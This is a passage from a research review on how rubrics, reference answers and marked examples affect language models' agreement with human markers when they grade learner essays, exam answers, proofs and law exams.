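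Habibullah and colleagues also show that grading error varies widely between models using the same rubric. Over all 570 scripts, Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of 1.64 marks and GPT-5.5 had one of 2.43, both smaller than the gap between the two human markers. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 5 had an average error of 3.54. Among 17 open-weight models, the error ranged from 2.85 for GLM-4-32B to 7.49 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, although those two models are the same size.

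## Does a fuller rubric make grades of English learners' essays more reliable?

A longer rubric has mostly changed how harshly models mark English learners' essays. It has done little to help them distinguish better essays from worse ones, and it has lowered some models' agreement with human markers.

Essay rubrics such as the TOEFL scale are not specific to a question, so the studies of learners' essays compare short and long versions of a general rubric. They do not compare a general rubric with one written for the essay question, so their scope is narrower than that of the code studies. The longer version mostly adds description of good writing, not steps like those in the anagram rubric. A grader told that a level 3 essay has somewhat developed explanations still has to decide how much development that is.

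### The TOEFL scale in three lengths

TOEFL11, a common test bed, is a public collection of 12,100 essays that people wrote during the TOEFL test in 2006 and 2007. The essays answer eight argumentative questions, and 1,100 come from speakers of each of 11 first languages, among them Arabic, Japanese and German. According to *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), ETS had at least two trained raters mark each essay from 1 to 5. It averaged the marks if they differed by a point or less and otherwise called in a third rater. The public version groups the averages into low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5) bands. Just over half the essays are medium.

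In 2023 Atsushi Mizumoto and Masaki Eguchi had GPT-3 mark the whole collection. Gayed reports a QWK of 0.388 between its marks and the ETS bands and 0.682 between repeated runs, so its runs agreed more with each other than with the raters. In 2024 Austin Pack and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Claude 2 on placement essays by English learners. Their overall scale, as Li and colleagues describe it, defined strong writing by clear organisation, linking devices and fully developed paragraphs with concrete details. GPT-4 came closest to the human marks, but the models' correlations with the human markers fell between two dates, which suggests that updates to the models changed how they graded.

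Yoshida tested the effect of the rubric by having Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash grade all of TOEFL11 with three prompts. One prompt contained the full 375-word TOEFL scale, one contained the 78-word summary, and one contained only an instruction to rate the response from 0 to 5.

Agreement with the experts, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was around 0.6. Claude, GPT and Llama agreed with the experts significantly better when given either the summary or the full scale than when given no rubric. The full scale beat the summary for Claude and Llama, but by less than 0.01, and for GPT the two did not differ significantly. Gemini 1.5 Flash's QWK fell as the rubric got longer, because it gave higher marks that were further from the experts'. Yoshida puts the usual agreement between experts at 0.8 to 0.9, so no version of the rubric brought any of the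 models close to that level.

Even without a rubric, the models were told that they were rating a high-stakes English exam for second-language learners. ETS publishes the TOEFL scale, so it was probably in their training data, and they may have applied something like it anyway.

TOEFL11's three bands also hide any gain in telling a 4 from a 5. Averaging the two raters' marks can penalize a grader that agrees with one of them. If one rater gives an essay 3 and the other gives it 4, the average of 3.5 puts it in the medium band, so a grader that gives it 4 counts as wrong.

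In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,100 of the TOEFL11 essays and found much the same. In their tables, QWK was 0.58 with the official scale, 0.59 with a simplified one and 0.57 with a single line giving little more than the range of marks. For a sample of about this size, Rangel and Davalos report 95% intervals of about ±0.035, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 mean very little. Agreement on these essays has risen from about 0.39 to about 0.6 since 2023, but it is hard to credit any of that rise to longer rubrics.

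### One overall mark or several separate ones

Yoshida's models gave one overall mark. Teachers of English often want separate marks for grammar, vocabulary and so on, and a full rubric can do more harm to these than to a single mark. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested both kinds of marking with five open-weight models: three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of gpt-oss.

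They used three sets of essays. ASAP 2.0, which Rangel and Davalos also used, has essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, each with a single mark from 1 to 6. According to *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by English learners on 29 questions. Human raters marked each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits: cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology (natural combinations of words), grammar and conventions (such as spelling and punctuation). DREsS, made for research on English as a foreign language, has 8,487 essays with marks for content, organisation and language. About a quarter come from undergraduates' classes, and the rest come from older datasets that its creators converted to the same rubric.

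For ELLIPSE, the short prompt gave the names of the six traits and the scale, from 1 for poor to 5 for excellent. The full prompt gave the whole rubric, which has thirty paragraphs, one for each of the five levels of each trait. For ASAP 2.0, the short prompt asked only for an overall mark from 1 to 6, and the full prompt described what each mark required.

On ASAP 2.0, all five models agreed better with the human marks when they had the full description. The QWK of Llama 3.1 70B, the best of them, rose from 0.533 to 0.601. On DREsS, the full description lowered agreement for all five, by 0.02 to 0.05. On ELLIPSE, Llama 3.1 70B's QWK fell from 0.321 to 0.235, the largest loss in the study.

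Kucia and colleagues conclude that short prompts generally work better for marking several traits. On ELLIPSE, that conclusion rests mostly on one model. Among the others, the fuller rubric lowered agreement with the human marks by only 0.011 for Llama 3.1 8B, raised it slightly for Llama 3.1 405B and the larger gpt-oss, and did not change it for the smaller gpt-oss. Four of the five models agreed so poorly with the human marks, at 0.21 or below with either prompt, that their small changes are weak evidence of how a usable grader would respond.

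### What the extra text changed

QWK falls if a model puts essays in a worse order, but it also falls if the model becomes harsher or bunches its marks. Kucia and colleagues publish the bias and the spread of the marks next to each QWK, which is enough to work out roughly how well the model's marks correlate with the human ones:

$$r \approx \text{QWK} \times \frac{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + b^2}{2\,s_h s_m}$$

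Here $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and machine marks (how far they spread around their average), and $b$ is the bias. When Llama 3.1 70B marked cohesion with the short prompt, the QWK was 0.566, the standard deviation was 0.56 for the machine marks and 0.66 for the human marks, and the bias was −0.12, which gives a correlation of 0.58. With the full rubric, the QWK dropped to 0.412 and the bias grew to −0.55, but the correlation was 0.59. The model ordered the essays just as well as before, and the drop in QWK came entirely from harsher marking.

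The same sum for every mark that Llama 3.1 70B gave looks like this:

| Dataset and mark | QWK, short | QWK, full | Bias, short | Bias, full | Correlation, short | Correlation, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall | 0.533 | 0.601 | −0.39 | −0.05 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 0.566 | 0.412 | −0.12 | −0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| ELLIPSE, syntax | 0.414 | 0.265 | −0.48 | −0.73 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
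| ELLIPSE, vocabulary | 0.278 | 0.236 | −0.55 | −0.67 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| ELLIPSE, phraseology | 0.247 | 0.132 | −0.74 | −1.07 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| ELLIPSE, conventions | 0.219 | 0.200 | −1.05 | −1.03 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 0.203 | 0.163 | −1.04 | −0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DREsS, language | 0.458 | 0.414 | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DREsS, organisation | 0.393 | 0.362 | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
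| DREsS, content | 0.391 | 0.407 | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The correlation never changes by more than 0.06, and over the six ELLIPSE traits it averages 0.51 with the short prompt and 0.50 with the full rubric. These correlations are approximate because they come from rounded averages over two parts of each dataset.

The gain on ASAP 2.0 has the same cause as the losses on ELLIPSE. On ASAP 2.0, the full description raised the model's average mark by a third of a point, almost to the human average, and widened the spread of its marks from 0.72 to 0.91, close to the human 1.01. The order of the essays barely changed.

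A constant offset is the easiest fault to correct, as with Grader A, whose marks were all one too low. A teacher who plans to adjust the marks can therefore worry less about the length of the rubric than the QWK figures suggest. Length matters more if students receive the raw marks, since the full rubric lowered cohesion marks by almost half a mark.

On grammar and conventions, Llama 3.1 70B marked learners about a full point too low on a five-point scale with either prompt, including the one with thirty paragraphs of rubric. Comparing the model's marks with human marks on a handful of essays is enough to reveal an error that large. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the human raters forgave mistakes that left the meaning clear. Their prompts also left out the writers' age, level and first language, so the model may have compared learners with an ideal native speaker.

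### Why more detail can lower agreement

Yoshida attributes Gemini 1.5 Flash's result to some models following instructions less well when the prompt is long. That may be true of that model, but length can't be the general cause, because the full descriptions for ASAP 2.0 were long and helped every model that Kucia and colleagues tried. Other researchers have also seen agreement rise after adding thousands of words of marked essays to a prompt.

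Kucia and colleagues think that the trait descriptions interfere with each other. A model given thirty paragraphs of them has to consider many demands at once and may default to grading strictly. A bare list of traits makes fewer demands. They did not run the obvious test of sending the model one trait at a time.

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, sent models one trait at a time, and the problem remained. They used 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English, which 80 trained raters had marked on ten traits and overall. They took the reference marks from the 12 raters who were consistent on every trait. For each trait, they gave each model the description that the raters had used and correlated its marks with the reference marks. They also correlated each model's overall marks with the same trait references.

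GPT-4.1's overall mark correlated more strongly with each of the three reported traits than its mark for that trait did. For language complexity, the correlation was 0.93 with the overall mark and 0.85 with the complexity mark. The corresponding figures were 0.92 and 0.81 for logic, and 0.91 and 0.34 for willingness to communicate. For Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, the overall mark correlated more strongly only for willingness to communicate.

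This is because the traits overlap. The raters' overall marks correlated at 0.98 or more with their marks on all three. When good writers are good at nearly everything, a model gains little from judging one trait in isolation and can easily go wrong. People find it hard too. Among all 80 raters, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, was 0.17 to 0.28 on the traits and 0.30 on the overall mark. A high correlation here means that GPT-4.1 can tell strong learners from weak ones, but not that it can judge a learner's grammar separately from their vocabulary.

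The wording of the scale may explain more than either length or overlap. A short prompt that calls 5 "excellent" and a rubric that requires flexible and effective use of syntax set different standards for the same score, and a model that applies the rubric literally will give fewer 5s. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) offers some evidence from outside essay marking. Five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. The study changed one feature of the scale at a time: its number of points, whether it allowed decimals, or whether it included negative numbers.

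Each change moved the scores by about a tenth of the scale on average, equivalent to 0.4 of a mark on a scale from 1 to 5. About one text in five moved to a different category, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic". Adding a rubric did not make the scores steadier. Jo and colleagues had reasoned that it would if vague criteria were to blame, but not if the trouble lay in how a model turns a judgment into a number.

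Kucia and colleagues' own figures contain a similar clue. With the short prompt on ASAP 2.0, Llama 3.1 70B matched the human mark on only 17.4% of essays, yet its average error was 0.73. If it had given only whole marks, as the prompt instructed, every miss would have been off by at least one mark, and the average error would have been at least 0.83. The model must often have given fractions, so part of the full rubric's effect was to make it use the scale properly.

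Very small models need the same kind of help. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) tested models that fit on a home computer. The best prompting method was to score each of the rubric's traits separately and combine the scores. The larger models got the full benefit only after the researchers stretched each trait's marks so that the lowest and highest in the batch reached the ends of the scale, so the result may not conflict with Kucia and colleagues' findings as much as it seems to.

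### Marked essays in place of more description

Human raters need more than a scale's wording to learn how to apply it. Harada and colleagues describe how raters mark sample essays, compare their marks and argue about the differences until they agree on what a 3 looks like. A model can get some of this understanding from a few marked essays in the prompt.

Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists*, had GPT-5.1 mark 450 essays using the full official rubric for ASAP 2.0. Its QWK was 0.566, which rose to 0.717 when they added 12 marked essays as examples, two for each level. Judging by the usual length of essays in that collection, the examples added about 4,000 words, over ten times the length of the full TOEFL scale.

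Most of the improvement came from the upper part of the scale. Without examples, GPT-5.1 matched the human markers on 44 of the 103 essays they had scored 4 and 2 of the 26 they had scored 5. With examples, it matched them on 63 and 8, though it still missed more than two thirds of the 5s. It did slightly worse with examples on essays scored 2 and 3. The examples seem to have taught the model to use the higher marks, which the rubric's descriptions of those levels had not done.

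These were American pupils, and there is less evidence of this kind on English learners. In 2023, Kevin Yancey and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short essays by learners on the CEFR scale, the European standard for language ability. Rangel and Davalos count that study among those where examples improved agreement substantially, and contrast it with Yoshida's finding on detailed rubrics.

Harada and colleagues instead used marked essays to rewrite the rubric. The model marks ten essays, compares its marks and reasons with the human marks, and drafts a new rubric. If the new rubric does better on a separate set of essays, it replaces the old one. They ran ten rounds of this with 200 marked essays in all. On TOEFL11, rewriting the one-line rubric raised its QWK from 0.57 to 0.64, overtaking the official scale. But rewriting the official scale lowered its QWK from 0.58 to 0.56, and only two of the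 five models improved on TOEFL11, against four of the five on American school essays. The rewritten rubrics contained explicit rules of the form "if you see this, give that mark".

Further training on marked essays improves agreement more. Gayed tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, on TOEFL11 after it had been trained on 480 marked TOEFL essays. With the full TOEFL scale in the prompt, the model reached a QWK of 0.702 and put 77.8% of the essays in the right band, although none of the eight questions had appeared in its training. Yoshida used different models, so the gap between 0.6 and 0.7 doesn't isolate the effect of training. Within every band, Gayed's model also gave higher marks to writers whose first language was European than to those whose first language was East Asian.

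Stronger models may need examples less. Rangel and Davalos gave Claude Fable 5.1 only the official ASAP 2.0 rubric, and its QWK on 50 essays was 0.748, about the level of agreement between human markers on that collection. With so few essays, the true figure could be from 0.59 to 0.85. They did not test the model without the rubric, so the result doesn't show that the rubric was responsible. No one appears to have tested the strongest current models on learners' essays with rubrics of different lengths.

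### Essay questions with a source text

A rubric can be more specific when an essay question comes with a text to read, because the grader can know what the answer should draw on. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, tested this with gpt-oss-120b on 1,500 answers by American pupils in grades 6 to 8, with one question per grade. Pupils in grade 6 read a story in which a babysitter frees a boy stuck between a washing machine and a dryer, and then retold it from another character's point of view.

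Every prompt contained the story, the question and the same 0-to-4 rubric. Some prompts added five marked answers to that question. Others added instructions based on evidence-centred design, a method test makers use to specify what a mark should show about a student and what counts as evidence for it. These instructions told the model what to expect of a pupil in that grade, how to tell copying from fair use of the story, and not to reward length for its own sake. They also explained that the question required every pupil to change the point of view, so doing so earned no credit beyond what the rubric allowed.

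| Added to the story, question and rubric | QWK, grade 6 | QWK, grade 7 | QWK, grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.639 |
| Five steps to reason through before marking | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Five marked answers | 0.700 | 0.691 | 0.710 |
| Evidence-centred instructions | 0.679 | 0.727 | 0.706 |
| Evidence-centred instructions and marked answers | 0.814 | 0.845 | 0.886 |

The marked answers and the instructions each helped, and together they helped far more. A marked answer can clarify the rubric's wording. For example, the rubric gives a 1 to a summary of the story and a 2 to an oversimplified narrative. One pupil retold the game of hide and seek in the boy's voice, in nine plain sentences with no dialogue, which could fit either description. The prompt included this answer with a mark of 1, which shows how to grade similar answers.

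The instructions also show that more text can help if it tells the model how to apply the rubric to this task. Longer descriptions of good writing, like those that Yoshida and Kucia and colleagues tested, do not give that guidance. The gain from combining the two may come partly from better examples, since Xiong and colleagues say their method also guides which ones to use. The two human raters still agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.94 to 0.96.

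The five reasoning steps, which took the model through clarity, development, organisation and language before it gave a mark, lowered agreement in every grade. With those steps, the model gave about 59% of the answers a 2, while the human raters gave 20% of them a 2.

Xiong and colleagues did not write a different rubric for each story, and their pupils were not learners of English. The nearest equivalent of the anagram steps would be a list, for each question, of the points a good answer should take from the source. Among studies of second-language writers, *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) comes closest to using such a list. Its nine criteria for graduate students' literature reviews include the choice of sources and how well the writer integrates them, but those criteria would suit a review on any topic.

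A list of content points would probably be easier for a model to apply than a phrase such as "somewhat developed", because each point is either in the essay or missing. But the mark would then depend on reading as well as writing. A learner who writes clear, accurate English but misunderstood the source would lose marks, and a teacher who wants to know how well the learner writes might not want that.

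## Which part of a rubric does the work, the criteria or the reference answer?

Lin removed one part of the rubric at a time and found that, for exam questions with an official answer, nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the reference answer. Studies of mathematical proofs and German law exams suggest that the criteria, which describe what earns each mark, matter more in those subjects, probably because most answers earn partial credit and a model solution doesn't show how much each part is worth.

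### Lin's exam experiment

Lin built a program that turns published exams into tests for language models. An expensive model reads the exam papers once and extracts each question, its official answer and any scoring criteria. Cheaper models then do all the grading, which saves money only if they grade well enough.

Lin tested this on 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations held between 2024 and 2026. The questions covered eight subjects, including Chinese, physics and civics, and were worth 1 to 25 marks each. Some asked for a short answer, others for an essay or a drawing, which the models described in words.

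Lin used GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model in its family, and Claude Sonnet 5, the middle one in its family. Each ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it replies. Each of these six versions answered all 24 questions. To represent the bottom and top of the scale, Lin added the blank sheet and the sheet of official answers described earlier. The same six versions then graded all eight sheets three times, giving 8 × 24 × 6 × 3 = 3,456 marks.

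On the models' own sheets, 95.6% of the variation in marks came from differences between answers and 0.2% from differences between graders. The remaining 4.3% came from particular graders marking particular answers more generously or harshly. The answers were to 24 different questions, so the 95.6% includes differences in how hard the questions were. These figures show that the choice of grader hardly mattered, but not that the graders could tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

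Reasoning effort affected the models' answers much more than their grading. Luna's answers earned 0.790 of full marks at low effort and 0.934 at high effort, while Sonnet's scored about the same at every setting. When the same models graded, more effort changed the average mark they gave by less than 0.01 of full marks. It did make Luna's grading more consistent, reducing the standard deviation of its marks for the same answer from 0.080 to 0.038.

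Lin also had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the expensive models from the same families, grade every sheet once. Their marks differed from the cheap graders' consensus by 0.030 to 0.039 of full marks, no more than the cheap graders differed from each other. The ICC was 0.813 between the two most expensive graders and 0.913 between the two cheapest.

Averaging the marks of several graders makes them more reliable, though there is little left to gain when a single grader's ICC is already 0.92. The standard formula for averaged marks gives about 0.96 for two graders and 0.99 for six. Lin concludes that one grader is enough, because the ICC was 0.923 on average for panels of two and 0.922 for the panel of six. But the form of ICC that Lin used estimates how reliable one grader's mark is, so it should stay about the same whatever the panel's size. A second grader also gives some protection against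 a bad choice of the first, since the worst pair had an ICC of 0.869.

Longer answers to a question tended to get higher marks, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Lin argues that the graders were rewarding coverage rather than length, because Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's but scored almost the same on average (0.868 and 0.875). That is plausible, but Sonnet's answers could also have been weaker, with their length making up the difference. Ruling that out would require human marks, which Lin didn't have.

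### Removing the criteria, then the answer

For the main test, Lin used the 12 questions with the most detailed scoring guidance. The six graders marked all eight sheets again with the criteria and levels removed but the official answer still in the prompt. They then marked the sheets a third time with only the question and the answer to be graded in the prompt.

| What the grader received | ICC | Change in average mark | Spread between writers |
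|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria, levels and official answer | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 of full marks | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 of full marks | 68% |

The last column shows how far apart the graders placed the six writers, relative to the full rubric. It is the median over the five questions where the writers' marks differed enough to measure.

Removing the criteria made almost no difference, while removing the answer as well made the graders more generous and less consistent. The effect on each question depended on whether a grader could solve it. A mathematics question and a civics question kept 108% and 102% of their original spread of marks. Questions that a grader could check only against the official answer kept between 30% and 36%, so good and bad answers got much the same mark. Effort also began to matter. Without the official answer, Luna's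 marks differed from the full-rubric consensus by 0.143 of full marks at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. Lin's explanation is that a grader without an answer has to solve the question first, and a more capable model does that better.

Other studies have also found that graders become more generous without a reference. A grader with nothing to compare a wrong answer with can mistake it for a correct one. When Habibullah and colleagues removed the model solution from their computer vision exam, Gemini Flash-Lite's scores went from 1.78 marks too low to 3.30 marks too high, out of 35.

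Lin's comparison between the criteria and the reference answer rests on nine of the 12 questions. The other three were essay questions for which the exam boards publish no official answer, so removing the criteria left the grader with nothing to mark against. The spread figures rest on only five questions, and the graders marked each sheet only once under each condition.

### When a low ICC means that every answer got the same mark

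The six questions with the ICC of 0.466 mentioned earlier had no published criteria, and four of them were essays. The graders disagreed about as much on each answer as they did in the group with criteria, where the ICC was 0.953, but they gave nearly every answer the same mark, which lowers the ICC.

The standard deviation of the answers' marks was 0.221 of full marks in the group with criteria and 0.043 in the group without. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, was therefore about 26 times smaller in the second group. If the first group's variance between answers shrank by that factor and the graders' disagreement stayed the same, its ICC would drop from 0.953 to about 0.43, close to the 0.466 that Lin measured.

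Repeat marks varied least on these questions, but a grader that gives everything 85% is very consistent and still can't tell students apart. Part of the drop to 0.628 in the 12-question test probably has the same cause, since the writers' marks moved closer together there too.

Essay scores stayed close together whatever the graders were given. Even with a 26-level rubric, the scores of the six models that wrote the essays differed by at most 0.04 of full marks. The models may write equally good essays, or the graders may be unable to judge prose, and there is no way to know which without human markers.

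No person marked any of the answers, so the experiment shows that the graders agreed with each other and got the two anchor sheets right, but not that an examiner would agree with them. Lin tested only Taiwanese exams, with the grading in Traditional Chinese. Capable models wrote all the answers, so few were the muddled, half-right answers that a real class produces, where criteria should matter most.

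### Proofs and law exams, where criteria matter more

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test. Three models wrote proofs for 145 problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table gives each model's average error, in marks, against the experts' scores.

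| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

For every model, the marking scheme helped more than the reference solution did. Adding the solution to the scheme helped only o3, and the other five models did worse, some slightly and some clearly.

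The marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad gives 1 mark for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for the deduction that follows from it, and 2 for proving a final lemma. A proof that stops after the counting argument can get at most 3. The reference solution contains the same steps but doesn't assign marks to them, so a grader using it alone would have to guess what an unfinished proof is worth. Without either document, o3 over-marked the weakest proofs by 1.7 marks on average, and it gave the strongest ones 0.8 marks less than it did with both.

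The design favours the scheme in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, so a grader with only the scheme had much of the solution's content. The experts also used those schemes to score the proofs. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its marks moved further from the experts', even though the experts had not followed their schemes rigidly. As with the student programs, part of the benefit comes from the grader and the markers using the same document.

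Lin's findings and those of Ma and colleagues may therefore both be right for the questions each tested. A short factual answer usually either matches the official answer or doesn't, so the criteria add little. Most of the proofs were incomplete, so the marks depended on how much credit to give for the part that was there. Ma and colleagues also measured how far the marks were from experts' marks, while Lin measured agreement among graders, which can be high even if they all give a half-finished answer the wrong mark. The choice of model also mattered more for proofs, although GPT-4o is much older than the cheap models Lin used.

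German law exams give a similar result. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, had 27 models grade 71 answers to a criminal law case and 16 to a public law case, on the German scale of 0 to 18. The rubric was a table showing which elements of an answer earn which points, so it was question-specific and gave some of the content as well as the weights. These are the QWKs between GPT-5, the best grader, and the human markers:

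| What GPT-5 received | Criminal law | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.309 | 0.576 |
| Sample solution | 0.392 | 0.793 |
| Rubric | 0.557 | 0.846 |
| Both | 0.599 | 0.911 |

The public law figure with both documents equals the best agreement between human markers, but it comes from only 16 answers. The rubric beat the sample solution for only 16 of the 27 models in criminal law and 15 in public law, and many of the weaker models agreed with the markers hardly better than chance. GPT-5.1 did worse with every addition in both subjects, and its QWK in public law fell from 0.596 with neither document to 0.361 with both. Still, *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, calls an analytic rubric written for the task the strongest way to bring a grader's marks closer to people's.

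A reference answer may matter more when the rubric describes quality only in general terms. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded 15 answers to questions written for a mock Thai bar exam. The official grading regulation has eight tiers, based on whether the conclusion matches the official answer and how good the reasoning is. The three models' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 when they had both the regulation and the official answer, 0.57 without the regulation and 0.47 without the official answer. With 15 answers these figures are rough, but it makes sense that agreement was lowest without the official answer, since a grader can't apply the tiers without knowing the right conclusion.

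Neither the regulation nor the official answer covered everything. Some candidates reached the correct conclusion without citing the section of the code that the official answer relied on, and the regulation does not specify how many points to deduct for that omission. On one such answer, three trained examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. The three models gave 5.5 to 6, and all of them noted the missing section. They could identify the omission from the official answer, but they would have needed a criterion to know how many points to deduct.

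### When the reference answer is wrong

If graders rely on a reference answer, an error in it could affect every student's mark. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* tested this by giving graders false solutions. Three people had marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from English school exams and university textbooks. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each answer with no solution, with the official solution, and with a false one. A model made the false solutions by changing the correct answer in a simple way, such as flipping a sign or multiplying by ten.

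Grading with a false solution was much less accurate than grading with none. When the five models' marks were averaged, the error was 12.7% of the available marks with no solution, 8.3% with the official one and 31.6% with the false one. Five multi-mark answers that the human markers had marked fully correct got zero from all five models because they didn't match the false solution. The ranking of answers was less affected, with a rank correlation of 0.772 against 0.885 with the official solution, because many wrong answers still got zero.

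The models were partly following their prompt, which instructed them to compare each answer with the solution and be strict, but also to credit other methods that were clearly correct. Asking them to check the solution first might have caught some of the errors, but the physicists did not try this.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found the opposite failure in older models. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and checked whether 13 models would still grade by the reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy against the supplied reference dropped from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. Most of the errors came from rejecting answers that matched the false reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the model believed. Longer instructions and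 worked examples did not solve the problem, and larger models were not reliably better.

GPT-5 did far better, dropping only from 97.6% to 95.3%. It was the newest model in the study, and the physicists' graders were of its generation or later. The two results are compatible if newer models follow the reference they are given more closely. The false references also differed, because the physicists altered the right answer slightly, while a random replacement could be absurd, such as a person who never played football as the answer to a question about goalkeepers.

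A teacher using a current model should therefore assume that it will apply a mistake in the answer key. Lin's sheet of official answers would not reveal the mistake, because a wrong answer copied from the key matches the key. Having a model write the key raises the risk and may bring little benefit. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) found that removing model-written sample solutions from a short-answer scoring system changed its accuracy by an average of 0.1 points on a 100-point F1 scale. Those graders were small models trained on marked answers, so a larger model without that training might gain more from sample solutions.

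### When there are several right answers

A correct reference answer can also mislead a grader if it is only one of several acceptable answers. In the physics study, without the official solutions, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero, typically calculations with plausible but wrong numbers. With the solutions, that happened only twice. But the number of answers that got zero from all five models and full marks from humans rose from 9 to 12. In one example, the solution was 9.4 yards and the grader rejected 9.361. Another question asked for a rough estimate of how many books fit in a library, so any sensible figure should have earned the mark.

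*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports the same imbalance for factual questions. Among 624 answers, graders comparing with a reference wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference was incomplete. So an answer that matches the reference is usually right, but one that doesn't may need a second look. On 26 answers that people considered correct but the reference-based labels marked wrong, graders with only the reference gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while graders with facts retrieved from other sources gave 0.65 to 0.78.

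Longer work has the same problem. On Habibullah and colleagues' computer vision exam, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B marked students 7.35 marks too low on average, and removing the model solution cut its error by 3.12 marks. The team suspects that the grader was penalizing answers that differed from that solution. On their machine learning exam, removing the solution hardly changed the error. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that a grader sometimes gave lower marks when a student's approach differed from the instructor's.

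One remedy is to list every accepted route in the rubric, as Pathak and colleagues do, but the list can include only routes the teacher has thought of. For solutions the teacher did not anticipate, the grader needs an instruction. The prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes the reference solution as an anchor "for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that a proof like it is good enough but other proofs may also be. It instructs the grader to match each step of an unfamiliar proof to the step in the grading scheme that serves the same purpose.

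Models differ in whether they can follow such an instruction. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible prompt of this kind with one that required strict adherence to the scheme. The flexible prompt worked better for o3, with an average error of 0.96 marks, against 1.10 with the strict one. The strict prompt worked better for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.23 against 1.34) and o4-mini (1.27 against 1.37), which both tended to be too generous when given discretion. The benefit of a strict prompt may therefore shrink as models improve, though nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models.

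### Tasks with no single answer

Some tasks have so many good answers that a reference can make grading less accurate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test in which a model looked for errors in summaries of news articles, given the article, a human-written reference summary, both or neither. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on correct sentences and on faulty ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

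With the article alone, the model scored 0.769. When it also had the correct human summary, its score fell to about 0.62 because the model began to reject accurate sentences, apparently because they didn't appear in the human version. With the human summary and no article, it scored 0.552, about the same as with neither (0.565). Two good summaries of one article can include different facts, so a difference between them doesn't mean either is wrong.

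In another test, giving the grader a reference answer helped more than giving it background knowledge. Balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with the background knowledge and 0.645 with neither.

Essays are closer to summaries in this respect. In the physics study, the models received the same guidance as the human markers, a list of course content and ideas that an essay might include. The guidance did not help the models rank the essays. The rank correlation between their average marks and the human average was 0.088 without it and −0.044 with it, and neither differs reliably from zero. But the five human markers barely agreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.054, so this test could not have shown a benefit even if there was one.

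## How should criteria be written and applied?

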